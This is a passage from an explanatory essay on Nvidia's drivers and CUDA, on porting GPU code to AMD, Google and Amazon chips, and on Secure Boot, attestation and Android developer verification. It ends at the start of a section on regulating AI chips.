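The free drivers benefit from this firmware and depend on it. Nouveau can load the GSP firmware, which lets it control the speed of recent cards. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* describes how the driver and the GSP exchange messages through two queues, and refers readers to Nvidia's published source code for the details. So Nvidia's open release has made Nouveau easier to write. But Nvidia can still change the messages in a new firmware version, and the volunteers then have to adapt their driver.

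Two newer projects cover other parts of the stack. NVK is a free user driver for Vulkan, a programming interface for graphics and general computation that several GPU makers support. Its own compiler shows that outsiders can produce machine code for Nvidia's GPUs without Nvidia's tools. Nova is a kernel driver meant to replace Nouveau on cards with a GSP. Its first code entered Linux in 2025.

In 2026, the owner of a recent Nvidia card can replace both of Nvidia's drivers with free software, Nouveau and NVK, and run AI programs that support Vulkan. The owner still needs Nvidia's signed firmware, and Nova's users will need it too. CUDA programs also need Nvidia's closed user driver, which does not work with Nouveau.

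### Nvidia's case for CUDA

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, five years before AlexNet showed how well GPUs suited neural networks. The company made CUDA work on ordinary gaming cards, so students and researchers could learn it on hardware they already owned. Without that investment, the outsiders in Hooker's account would have had a much harder time discovering what GPUs could do for AI. A company that controls the chip, compiler and libraries can also improve them together, which is harder when several companies have to agree on a standard.

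Nvidia gives the toolkit away and recovers its cost by selling chips. This is the best reason for the clause on translation, since a competitor that ran compiled CUDA programs on cheaper chips would benefit from software it had not paid to develop. But Compaq benefited similarly from programs developers had written for the IBM PC, and customers gained from the competition. A competitor also has to write and tune its own matrix library, because the CUDA licence separately prohibits copying Nvidia's.

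Customers can also usually buy a newer GPU without rewriting their programs, because the driver can compile PTX for the new chip. Nvidia's licence describes compatibility between versions as the general practice, but lets the company make incompatible changes without notice.

Nvidia's earlier driver documentation listed the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, while the newer documentation starts with Turing. Current drivers therefore no longer support the P100, a Pascal chip from 2016. Its owner can keep using an old driver, but nobody outside Nvidia can update the driver's closed part for a future version of Linux.

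In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a letter from Nvidia and 24 other companies that opposed "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. The letter described open weights as a way to keep AI's benefits "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands" (GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI* (2026)). It also compared the issue to early open source software, a comparison that Lichtenberg (2026) summarised as a warning to Washington not to over-restrict a new technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the companies sells access to a closed frontier model.

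Huang returned to the subject on 1 December, when two House committees questioned him in private. His five-page opening statement also argued against tighter controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). The next day, Ahmed (2026, *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*) linked the statement to the aims of securing a future for open-weight AI and keeping CUDA relevant. Huang told the committees that open models help researchers test AI systems and help new companies build on them, but that models should first undergo rigorous evaluation (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models*).

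Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, repeated the case for open models to a Senate committee on 3 December. He also argued that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is "built on American technology". The statement does not mention CUDA, and its case for openness covers models but not the drivers and libraries they run on.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, since everyone who downloads one needs a chip to run it. Open-weight models do make it easier to choose where to run AI, including on a rival's chips, so that interest doesn't make the argument for them wrong.

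Nvidia has warned that US export restrictions could help Huawei set global standards, because Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips will write software for Huawei's instead. The warning is persuasive only if developers tend to stay with the software they learn first, and that tendency is hard to reconcile with any suggestion that customers can easily leave CUDA.

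## Running the same program on other makers' chips

Developers can move a CUDA program to another maker's chip by replacing one of several layers of the stack. These methods differ in how much of the program has to change and in what tends to go wrong.

| Route | Example | What the developer changes | Common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the source code | AMD's HIP | Converts the code with a tool, then repairs the rest | Code that assumes Nvidia's hardware |
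| Recompile the source code | SCALE | Only the compiler | Needs the source code |
| Imitate Nvidia's driver | ZLUDA | Nothing | Missing functions |
| Use a neutral language | Vulkan, SYCL, OpenCL | Rewrites the kernels | New chip features arrive late |
| Use a compiler for many chips | Triton | Rewrites the kernels | Each chip needs its own tuning |
| Rely on a framework | PyTorch with TorchTPU or TorchNeuron | The name of the device | Custom kernels |

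### Translating and recompiling CUDA

HIP is AMD's counterpart to CUDA, and its functions have almost the same names. For example, HIP's version of `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory, is `hipMalloc`. AMD's free "hipify" tools swap such names automatically, and AMD's compiler turns the result into machine code for its GPUs.

A converted program can still give wrong answers. Nvidia's GPUs run threads, the parallel copies of a kernel, in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre GPUs use groups of 64. If a kernel stores one yes-or-no result per thread in a 32-bit number, that number can hold only half of a group's results on the AMD chip. A programmer has to find and rewrite that code.

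SCALE, a compiler from the British company Spectral Compute, replaces nvcc. It compiles unmodified CUDA source code, including hand-written fragments of PTX, for AMD GPUs, so developers can keep one version of their program. But SCALE is proprietary, so they also depend on Spectral Compute.

ZLUDA can run CUDA programs on AMD cards without their source code. A CUDA program normally loads Nvidia's user driver when it starts. ZLUDA supplies a library with the same functions, which the program loads instead, and translates the program's PTX into machine code for the AMD card. It also has to replace libraries such as cuBLAS, and one missing function can stop the program. ZLUDA cannot translate a program that contains only Nvidia machine code and no PTX.

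Translation need not slow a program much. When Phoronix tested ZLUDA in 2024, the CUDA version of Blender, a 3D graphics program, ran slightly faster through ZLUDA on AMD cards than Blender's own HIP version did. The project has had trouble keeping a sponsor, though. Its author, Andrzej Janik, began it for Intel's GPUs, and AMD then funded it for about two years. Janik published the code in February 2024 after AMD stopped funding it, but took it down that August when AMD withdrew its permission, and had to rebuild ZLUDA from an older version.

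### Neutral languages and compilers

OpenCL, Vulkan and SYCL are standards from the Khronos Group, a consortium whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Intel. OpenCL dates from 2008. SYCL lets programmers write GPU kernels in ordinary C++. Developers compile a Vulkan kernel to SPIR-V, an intermediate code similar to PTX, and each card maker's driver turns that into machine code. Unlike PTX, SPIR-V changes only when Khronos members agree.

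Agreeing on a common standard takes time. In 2019 Nvidia released its own extension giving Vulkan programmers access to the matrix circuits in its GPUs. Khronos did not adopt a common version until 2023, so programmers who needed the speed in the meantime had a good reason to write for Nvidia's cards.

Existing programs also need converting. Intel offers a free tool that converts CUDA code to SYCL, and it estimates that the tool handles 90–95% of the code automatically. In a program of 100,000 lines, that leaves 5,000 to 10,000 lines to convert by hand, which would cost $55,000 to $110,000 at Thompson and Spanuth's rate of $11 a line. The true cost is probably higher, because the lines the tool can't convert tend to be the difficult ones.

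A program that runs everywhere may still run well on only one chip. Simon Pennycook and colleagues at Intel proposed a way to measure this in 2016. For each of n machines, e is the program's speed as a fraction of the best known speed on that machine:

performance portability = n ÷ (1/e₁ + 1/e₂ + … + 1/eₙ)

A program that reaches 95% of the best speed on an Nvidia card and 40% on an AMD card scores about 56%. The ordinary average would be 67.5%, but the formula gives more weight to the lower result. A program that fails on even one of the machines scores zero.

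Triton, a programming language and compiler that OpenAI released in 2021, automates some of the tuning that CUDA programmers do by hand, such as deciding how threads share the work and when to move data into the chip's fast memory. Programmers describe operations on whole blocks of a matrix, and the compiler arranges these details for Nvidia, AMD or Intel GPUs. PyTorch's `torch.compile` function can write Triton kernels automatically. Somebody still has to find a good block size for each chip. On Nvidia cards, Triton produces PTX, so the program still needs Nvidia's driver.

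### The October 2026 releases

Most AI developers don't write kernels. They can easily switch to another chip if its maker has already connected it to PyTorch, and in October 2026 Amazon and Google released new software for this purpose.

Amazon announced TorchNeuron, for its Trainium chips, on 19 October and opened a public beta the next day. A programmer who sends a model to an Nvidia card with `.to('cuda')` writes `.to('neuron')` instead. As Simpson (2026) explains in *Introducing TorchNeuron*, the software uses PrivateUse1, a slot that PyTorch provides for outside hardware. PyTorch then passes each operation to Amazon's routine for it, much as it passes a matrix multiplication to cuBLAS on an Nvidia card. Programs that use PyTorch's newer `torch.accelerator` functions, which do not mention any maker, need no change, according to AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?*

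TorchNeuron is Amazon's third version of PyTorch support since 2019, according to AWS. It is free software under the Apache 2.0 licence. Radar Digital's *Amazon TorchNeuron enables running PyTorch on Trainium chips* (2026) reports more than 30 early customers.

The beta works only on Trainium2 and Trainium3, not on Amazon's older AI chips. PyTorchKR's *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026) also reports that the beta's compiled mode, the faster way to run a model, cannot yet handle inputs of varying size. It recompiles the model for each new size, so Amazon and Hugging Face advise developers to pad their inputs to a fixed length. If a developer pads a 600-token prompt to 1,000 tokens, 40% of the positions the chip processes are empty.

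Amazon has also contributed code to PyTorch itself that separates several key functions from Nvidia's GPUs, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold*. This may matter more than TorchNeuron in the long run. Many PyTorch functions began under the name `torch.cuda`, so other chip makers had to imitate them or ask each library's developers to add special cases. Once a function is no longer tied to Nvidia's GPUs, any chip maker can support it, including small ones that Amazon has no particular reason to help. Wheatley describes TorchNeuron and Google's TorchTPU as new versions of PyTorch, but both plug into the ordinary one, so neither splits the project.

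Google introduced TorchTPU in April 2026 and published its code on 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026). Google developed it with Meta's PyTorch team to replace PyTorch/XLA, its first attempt, from 2020, at running PyTorch on its AI chips. With PyTorch/XLA, programmers had to mark which code to compile, wait a long time for the compiler and do without eager mode, in which PyTorch runs each operation immediately, which makes debugging easy.

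TorchTPU has an eager mode and a compiled mode. In compiled mode, PyTorch turns the model into a graph of operations. TorchTPU converts the graph into an intermediate form called StableHLO, which Google's XLA compiler turns into instructions for the TPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*.

Google's team ran the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face without rewriting them, according to Simpson's *Introducing TorchTPU* (2026). This is good evidence for popular models, which mostly use standard operations, but weaker evidence for research code full of custom kernels. The team warned that changing the device name does not give a TPU's best speed, because a model designed for GPUs may divide its data into sizes that suit them. Developers can write custom kernels in Pallas, part of Google's JAX framework, or in Helion, a kernel language from the PyTorch project. Amazon offers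 its own kernel interface for Trainium. A developer who rewrites CUDA kernels for Pallas or Amazon's interface has to rewrite them again to leave Google or Amazon.

### How fast the moved programs run

Google says it has tested training with TorchTPU on up to 8,000 of its Ironwood TPUs, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). When training Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, TorchTPU reached up to 52% utilisation, which is the arithmetic the model needs divided by the most the chips could do in the same time. Google also reported that speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to 8,192.

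A second Google project gives a rough idea of how much speed the PyTorch route loses. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining an open model that the Allen Institute for AI had built with PyTorch on GPUs. The retraining used MaxText, Google's own training software, and reached up to 57.4%. Qwen3-8B's 52% is about a tenth lower. The models and software differ and both figures are best cases, so the comparison only suggests that the loss is small.

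The Olmo project was also a demanding test of correctness. The Allen Institute had published its data, code and logs, and the Google team's model matched the original's results on data not used in training. But the team had rewritten the training program for another framework, which is far more work than changing a device name.

Google's other figure, from the Indian company Zenteiq.ai, is less relevant to portability. Zenteiq's daily output on 1,000 TPUs rose from 1.47 billion to 5.97 billion tokens after it adopted new software for routing requests. It used TPUs before and after, so the gain doesn't show what happens when a program is moved from GPUs.

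SemiAnalysis, which runs the open-source benchmark InferenceX, published the first outside test of Ironwood for inference. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reported that Ironwood delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs. The test used a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, and a version of TorchTPU that Google had not yet released publicly.

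Most of Ironwood's lead over the B200 in tokens per dollar comes from price. 卜 reports in *SemiAnalysis：谷歌TPU杀入英伟达腹地，Ironwood每美元性能最高领先B200 50%* that an Ironwood chip produced 9,364 tokens a second in total and a B200 produced 8,903 when each user received 20 tokens a second. Ironwood was only 5% faster but gave 50% more tokens per dollar, which implies that the B200 cost about 43% more per hour. Nvidia remained ahead with 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood's circuits do not directly support. Its GB300 racks, which used a more advanced method of dividing work between chips, also delivered about 30% more tokens per dollar at medium response times.

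In November, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) published results for AgentX, a harder test from SemiAnalysis that imitates AI agents holding long conversations.

| Model | Format on the TPU | Ironwood's tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 8-bit | 1.2 to 2.7 times those of Nvidia's B200 and B300 and AMD's MI355X; behind Nvidia's 4-bit results |
| Qwen3.5 | 8-bit | Ahead of Nvidia's GB300 at 8 bits; level with it at 4 bits |
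| Kimi K3 | 4-bit weights | Competitive with GB300 racks; 1.15 to 2.5 times those of four other Nvidia and AMD systems |
| Muse Spark Open | 4-bit weights | Competitive, although Meta designed the model for GPUs |

These results are strong evidence that large open-weight models can run economically on TPUs, but weaker evidence that moving programs to TPUs is easy. Two of the four came from RadixArk and Inferact, start-ups that work with Google on TorchTPU, and Google's engineers had tuned Pallas kernels for the September test. A customer without such help should expect worse results. Comparisons of performance per dollar also don't measure how much speed a program loses when it moves, because a cheap chip can perform better per dollar even if much of its capacity is wasted.

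In November, Google also published ten results from MLPerf Training v6.1, an industry benchmark with common rules. Google ran these on both Ironwood TPUs and Nvidia GPUs (Google, 2026).

### AI agents that port code

AI systems could make all these routes cheaper. Porting suits them fairly well, because the original program shows what the new one should produce.

For the 2025 project CASS, Ahmed Heakl and colleagues collected about 70,000 matched pairs of programs for Nvidia and AMD GPUs and trained small language models to translate between them. The models translated source code between CUDA and HIP correctly 95% of the time, better than AMD's hipify tool. They translated one maker's machine code into the other's correctly only 37.5% of the time. In more than 85% of the test cases, the translated programs performed as well as native ones.

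Language models had more trouble with whole projects. The ParEval-Repo benchmark, also from 2025, tested them on translating complete scientific programs from one GPU programming system to another. They handled small programs but failed on larger ones, mostly because they wrote faulty build instructions or mishandled connections between files.

Other tests in 2025 measured speed. In KernelBench, which contains 250 AI tasks, the best models wrote a kernel that was correct and as fast as PyTorch's own for fewer than a fifth of them. The start-up Gimlet Labs got better results by asking eight models to write kernels for Apple's GPUs and keeping the fastest correct one for each task. Across 215 tasks, the chosen kernels ran on average 1.87 times as fast as PyTorch's standard version. Apple's GPUs had received much less tuning than Nvidia's, so there was more room for improvement.

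Programming agents have become much more capable since then, so these success rates are probably too low for today's agents. Chip makers now use agents in this work too. Amazon relied on them to evaluate TorchNeuron, according to Amazon Science's *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon’s new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips* (2026). Google has released a preview of agents that help developers set up, diagnose and tune PyTorch programs on TPUs.

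If agents halved the $3 million porting cost in the earlier example of a company considering leaving Nvidia, its total switching cost would fall from $7 million to $5.5 million. The smallest yearly computing budget at which switching pays would drop from about $7.8 million to $6.1 million. The effect is modest because delays and faults make up more than half of the original cost, and agents do not necessarily reduce them.

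Nvidia can use agents too. According to Shan and colleagues, the company responded to Google's results by assigning engineers and large numbers of agents to improve its own, but its first new submission was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than Google's across most of the test.

### What the law allows

ZLUDA and SCALE have to reproduce the names and behaviour of CUDA's functions, which raises a copyright question. The closest American precedent is *Google v. Oracle*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021. When Google built its Android phone system, it copied about 11,500 lines of declarations from Java, a programming platform that Oracle later bought. Declarations name each function and specify what it takes and returns. Google itself wrote nearly all the code that carries out the functions.

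The court ruled for Google by six votes to two. It assumed, without deciding, that copyright covers declarations, and held that the copying was fair use, an exception that depends on four factors. The declarations were more functional than creative, and Google had used them to build something new. It had copied only 0.4% of the 2.86 million lines at issue, and Android did not replace Java in its existing market. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that Google had badly damaged Oracle's market and that the court should have settled the copyright question first.

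A company that imitates CUDA could rely on most of this reasoning, because it also writes its own code behind familiar names and lets programmers keep using what they have learned. But the court gave weight to Google's use of Java's declarations in smartphones, while ZLUDA lets AMD cards compete directly with Nvidia's for the same programs, so a court might weigh the effect on the market differently. The defence is good, but its success would depend on the facts of each case.

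Copyright is only part of the risk. The British company World Programming wrote software that could run programs written in the language of the American company SAS. In 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that copyright does not protect a program's functions or its programming language. But in 2017 a US appeals court held World Programming liable for breaking SAS's licence, which prohibited reverse engineering, and upheld an award of about $79 million.

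Nvidia's clause on translating CUDA output could create a similar risk for anyone who has accepted the licence. Developers have more protection in the EU, where the Software Directive lets them decompile a program when this is indispensable for making another program work with it. The directive also voids contract terms that forbid such decompiling. A translation project could therefore be lawful in Germany but a breach of contract in the United States.

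### Links between chips

A large model that moves to another maker's accelerators also has to use different connections between chips. Software can hide this difference fairly easily. TorchTPU and TorchNeuron both support PyTorch's standard functions for sharing data between chips, so a program can request the exchange the same way on either. It is harder to match the speed of NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips.

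UALink is the main attempt at an open alternative to NVLink. A consortium that includes AMD, Amazon, Google, Intel, Meta and Microsoft published its first full specification in April 2025. UALink can connect up to 1,024 accelerators, and each port carries 800 gigabits (100 GB) a second in each direction. An accelerator would need nine ports to match NVLink's 900 GB a second on a Blackwell GPU. Because the specification is open, customers could in principle buy accelerators from one company and switches from another.

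Support for UALink is divided. Broadcom, an early backer, turned to a rival approach based on Ethernet, the common networking standard. Google's TPUs use Google's own links. Nvidia responded in May 2025 with NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies connect their chips to NVLink as long as the system includes Nvidia technology. Amazon belongs to the UALink consortium, but in December 2025 it said its future Trainium4 chip would support NVLink Fusion. That could make Amazon's servers easier to build, but it would leave Nvidia in control of the connection.

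### Who can move, and where to

Making programs easier to move between makers' chips mainly helps companies that rent or buy accelerators in bulk. Google and Meta's presentation *TorchTPU* (2026) describes portability as "an operational necessity" at large scale. Biran (2026) of Amazon makes a similar case in *Pluggable PyTorch LLM Inference Architecture with vLLM and AWS Neuron Backends* for software that serves models on several makers' chips without splitting into separate versions. Large customers can shift work to whichever cloud is cheapest or has capacity, and competition for their business may lower prices for smaller customers too.

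Students can now move their programs to Google's TPUs, but they have to rent the chips because few customers can own them. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, buying about 400,000 and renting the rest. Tom's Hardware reports that TPUs also now run in Meta's own data centres.

The friend in the translation example, who owns another brand of card, gains little from TorchTPU or TorchNeuron. HIP, Vulkan and ZLUDA are more useful because they work on consumer cards. These projects have attracted less attention than the cloud companies' releases, and ZLUDA has depended heavily on one programmer.

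A program can move from Nvidia's chips to Google's or AMD's, but none of the routes lets its users replace the code closest to the chip. Anyone can now read and change TorchTPU, but Google has long distributed the library that produces and runs the final TPU instructions only in compiled form. AMD's GPUs also need closed firmware.

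## Devices and chips that check which software may run

On many devices, the code closest to the chip determines what other software can run. Nvidia's cards run only GPU firmware that Nvidia has signed, and makers of PCs and phones check whole operating systems the same way. Google has begun to apply a related check to Android apps. The second condition for an open platform is that a machine's owner decides what runs on it. These checks can support or violate that condition, depending on who chooses the keys the device trusts.

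### How signed start-up works

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The device's maker keeps the private key secret and stores the matching public key in the device. Before releasing a program, the maker computes the program's hash, a number that changes if anyone alters the program, and combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature. The device can check signatures with the public key but cannot create them.

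The arithmetic of RSA, a common signature method, works with small numbers too. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the program's hash is 5:

signature = remainder of 5⁷ ÷ 33 = 14

check = remainder of 14³ ÷ 33 = 5

The check gives 5, which matches the program's hash, so the device starts the program. If someone alters the program and its hash becomes 6, the old signature still gives 5, so the device does not start it. Anyone could work out the private key from a number as small as 33, so real keys use numbers of about 600 digits.

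A device repeats this check in a chain as it starts up. The processor first runs a small program that the maker has fixed in the chip along with a public key. That program checks and starts the firmware. The firmware checks the boot loader, which checks and loads the operating system's kernel. The kernel may then check drivers and apps. Every later check depends on the first program and its key, which nobody can change after manufacture.

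A device can also record what it starts instead of blocking it. Most recent PCs contain a security chip or firmware called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Before each stage starts, the previous one sends its hash to the TPM, which updates a stored value:

new value = hash of (old value, hash of the next program)

As a computer starts, its Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores a value calculated from each piece of software that loads and the previous value. Because each value depends on all the earlier ones, a malicious program that starts late cannot erase the evidence of how the machine started. In remote attestation, a company's server checks that evidence. It sends the device a random number, which prevents the device from reusing an old answer, and the TPM signs the number and the stored value with a private key that never leaves the TPM. The server then compares the value with a list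 of software it accepts. The owner of such a machine may be free to install anything, but the company can deny service to any system that isn't on its list.

| Device | Whose keys it trusts when sold | Can the owner approve other software? | Free systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most PCs | The PC maker's and Microsoft's | Yes, or turn the check off | Linux, usually with a Microsoft signature |
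| Macs with Apple's chips | Apple's | Yes, with the owner's password | Linux on some models |
| Google Pixel phones | Google's | Yes, after unlocking the phone | Independent versions of Android |
| iPhones | Apple's | No | None on recent models |

### Linux and the PC's expiring keys

On a PC, the checking system is called Secure Boot. Manufacturers such as Lenovo and Dell hold the top key in each PC, according to the security company Eclypsium. That key controls who may change a second set of keys, which controls the lists of accepted and banned signers. Microsoft's certificates are on the accepted list of nearly every PC.

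Linux distributions therefore start with a small program called shim, which Microsoft signs. Shim contains the distribution's own key and uses it to check the next program, so Debian, for instance, can release a new kernel without asking Microsoft to sign it. Owners can usually add their own key to shim, replace the keys in the firmware or turn Secure Boot off. The Debian Wiki (2026) nevertheless calls Microsoft a gatekeeper for Linux and notes that the arrangement is very unpopular with some people.

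Microsoft's certificate for signing shim expired on 27 June 2026, according to the Linux distribution AlmaLinux (2026). Computers kept starting because Secure Boot checks signatures but not expiry dates. However, Microsoft now signs new software with a certificate it created in 2023, which many older PCs do not have. It did not sign shim with this certificate until October 2025. On 10 June 2026, 17 days before the old certificate expired, Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* announced a version of shim with both signatures. Debian prepared one too.

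The next security fix to shim can carry only the new signature. If a manufacturer has stopped updating an old PC, the owner will have to install the new certificate with a tool such as fwupd. Some new PCs trust only the new certificates and will not start older Linux installation discs. *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration* (Edge, 2025) pointed out that many Linux users depend on Microsoft's key without knowing it.

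So PCs still meet the second condition, but owners' control rests partly on company policy. In 2012 Microsoft required makers of Windows 8 PCs with Intel-type processors to let owners turn Secure Boot off, and forbade makers of ARM devices from allowing it. In 2015 it let PC makers decide whether to offer the option, and most have kept it.

### Locked phones

Apple builds its own key into the iPhone and gives owners no way to add another. EU rules have made Apple allow other app stores in the EU, but not other operating systems. The iPhone's lock is a policy rather than a technical necessity, since Macs contain closely related chips and Apple lets their owners approve a different system. Volunteers have brought Linux to the M1 and M2 Macs.

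Android phone makers differ on whether owners can replace the operating system. Google lets Pixel owners unlock the phone (which erases its data), install another system and lock the phone again with that system's key. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, is installed this way. Samsung removed the unlocking option in its 2025 software, One UI 8.

Attestation can penalise owners who use this freedom. An app can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether a phone runs a system that Google has certified, and some banking apps won't run on phones that fail. A Pixel with GrapheneOS checks every stage of its start-up, but it fails the service's stricter tests because GrapheneOS's key is not on Google's list. Google's interface for its Gemini Nano model also doesn't work on phones with an unlocked bootloader.

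### Google's verification of Android developers

Android has always required developers to sign their apps, but they could choose their own keys. A phone checked only that an update was signed with the same key as the version already installed. Google's new rule adds a check that the developer has registered the key and the app's name with Google.

Google's developer verification rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from Google Play and six phone makers' stores (Keverenge, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, 2026). Google will apply it at those seven stores worldwide from January 2027, then to every source of apps over several months, according to Pogorelec's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026). The rule covers certified devices, which come with Google's services. By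 one count, these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China (The Hacker News, *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries*, 2026). The rule does not apply to GrapheneOS and similar systems because they are not certified.

People can still install unregistered apps. They turn on a setting meant for developers, authenticate, restart the phone and wait 24 hours, after which they can allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely. People who install apps from a computer with adb, Android's developer tool, do not have to wait. Google says it added the delay because scammers often stay on a call with victims and press them to install a malicious app. A day's wait gives the victim time to think or ask someone.

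Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, objects that full registration requires a fee, government identification and evidence of the developer's private signing key. Its claim that the rule irrevocably blocks people from choosing their own software is overstated, because there are two ways around the rule. Students and hobbyists can use a free account without identification. Google first limited these accounts to sharing apps with 20 devices (Android Developers Blog, 2026) and later raised the limit to 50.

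If the translation program were an Android app, its owner could register for a free account and send the adapted copy to the friend. Otherwise the friend would have to go through the 24-hour procedure. Neither is a great obstacle for two people, but the burden is heavier for someone who wants to publish a modified app to thousands of strangers without giving Google a name, as free software licences permit.

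F-Droid, the most popular store for free Android apps, predicted that registration would end the project. According to heise online's *F-Droid*, it said it could not register apps on behalf of their authors or force volunteers to register themselves. Google has since published a guide for apps in such stores, and F-Droid announced a completely rewritten version 2.0 in September (Mehta, 2026, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*). F-Droid evidently expects to continue, but its prediction will not really be tested until Google extends the rule to all sources.

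Google reports that registered apps already account for more than 99% of installations. That supports its view that few users will notice, but free software may make up a disproportionate share of the remainder. Google has also said that it found 50 times more malware in apps from the internet than in Google Play. That comparison groups F-Droid, which reviews source code, with scam websites, so it does not justify treating them the same way.

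### AI processors and features tied to one system

Many laptops and phones now have a neural processing unit (NPU), a small accelerator that uses little power. Linux has included free kernel drivers for Intel's NPUs since 2023 and for AMD's since 2025, though both need closed firmware. Qualcomm's tools for preparing models for its NPUs are proprietary. Apple has not published a Linux driver or detailed documentation for its Neural Engine. Other companies' apps normally reach it through an Apple framework on Apple's own systems. Volunteers worked out how NPUs from the Chinese company Rockchip operate, and their free driver entered Linux in 2025.

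A missing NPU driver is less serious than a locked start-up because the owner can still run a model on the laptop's processor or graphics chip. The NPU's main benefit is longer battery life, since it reads the same main memory as those chips, and memory speed usually limits how fast a language model can generate text.

Companies also tie AI features to their own operating systems without locking the hardware. Microsoft offers Recall, which lets people search a record of their past activity, only on Windows 11, although many of the same laptops can run Linux. Apple's AI features run only on Apple's systems. Linux users can replace some of these features with open-weight models, but have to assemble the parts themselves. Nvidia's DGX Spark, by contrast, comes with a version of Ubuntu Linux.

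### What the checks protect

Signed start-up protects against malware that loads before the operating system and hides from it. The Debian Wiki advises users to keep Secure Boot on for this reason, despite its complaints about Microsoft. But BlackLotus, malware that criminals began selling in 2022, got past Secure Boot by loading an old, Microsoft-signed Windows start-up program with a known flaw.

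The checks also help protect against theft. A TPM can withhold the key to an encrypted disk unless the recorded start-up values match the expected ones, so a thief who replaces the start-up software cannot read the files. Apple's Activation Lock, introduced in 2013, stops a thief from setting up a stolen iPhone without the owner's password. Over the next year, iPhone thefts fell by about 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, although other changes may have contributed.

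Attestation can also protect people who use someone else's computer, a case for which Doctorow had no general solution. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too large for a phone, the phone encrypts each request so that only servers running approved software can read it. Apple publishes the hashes of that software in a public log and lets outside researchers examine the programs. The check restricts Apple, which owns the servers, to protect the user. Users still have to trust that Apple built the hardware honestly.

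Someone with physical access to a server can sometimes defeat attestation. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they recovered secret attestation keys by attaching equipment costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. An attacker with such keys can forge proofs about what software a machine is running.

Most of these benefits don't require the maker to keep sole control. A Pixel owner who installs another system and locks the phone again keeps the protection against malware and theft. The owner gets what Doctorow calls "certainty" and also chooses the keys. Scams are harder to prevent this way because the scammer persuades the owner to approve the malicious app. A delay, unlike a permanent block, still leaves the decision with the owner. Attestation should also be judged by whether owners can refuse to send a report, or send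 one about software they chose, without losing a service they need.

### GPLv3 and the Linux kernel

TiVo sold video recorders that ran Linux. It published its changes to the source code, as version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv2) requires, but the recorders would not run a version that an owner had modified. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the licence, responded in 2007 with GPLv3. GPLv3 requires anyone who sells a consumer device containing software under that licence to give the owner the information needed to install and run a modified version, including any keys.

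The rule allows a device to check signatures if the owner can add a key or turn the check off. The maker can withdraw support from a modified device, or bar it from a network that the changes harm. The rule exempts devices sold only for business use and devices whose software nobody, including the maker, can change.

Linux stayed under GPLv2. Torvalds had licensed the kernel under version 2 only, without the usual option to use later versions, and thousands of contributors held rights in it, so changing the licence would have required permission from a great many people. He also opposed the new rule because he thought developers could ask for improved source code in return for their work but should not dictate how a company designed its hardware, and he considered signatures useful for security. In 2006 ten leading kernel developers published a statement against the draft licence, partly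 because they feared that incompatible licences would divide free software.

Linux, which Android uses, is not under GPLv3, so phone makers can ship it on phones that owners cannot unlock. GPLv3 would have given owners a legal claim to the keys needed to install modified versions, but manufacturers might have chosen another kernel. Apple did something similar with a smaller program, the Bash command shell. It kept an old version for years after Bash moved to GPLv3, then made a different shell the default. A licence's influence on manufacturers depends on how hard the program is to replace, and Linux was less established in consumer devices in 2007, when GPLv3 was released, than it is now.

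### The case for regulating AI chips

Governments have their own reasons to want hardware that can be checked. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI's other ingredients are difficult to control because anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models. Chips are physical objects, and four properties make large quantities of them easier to regulate:

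- Large AI projects are detectable, because they often need thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power.
- Access is excludable, because a seller or government can withhold a chip from a particular buyer.
- Computing power is quantifiable, so officials can set a limit and check whether a company has exceeded it.
- The supply chain is concentrated, so rules for a few companies reach almost everyone.

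The amount of computing in a training run is simple to estimate:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × seconds × share of the chips' speed in use

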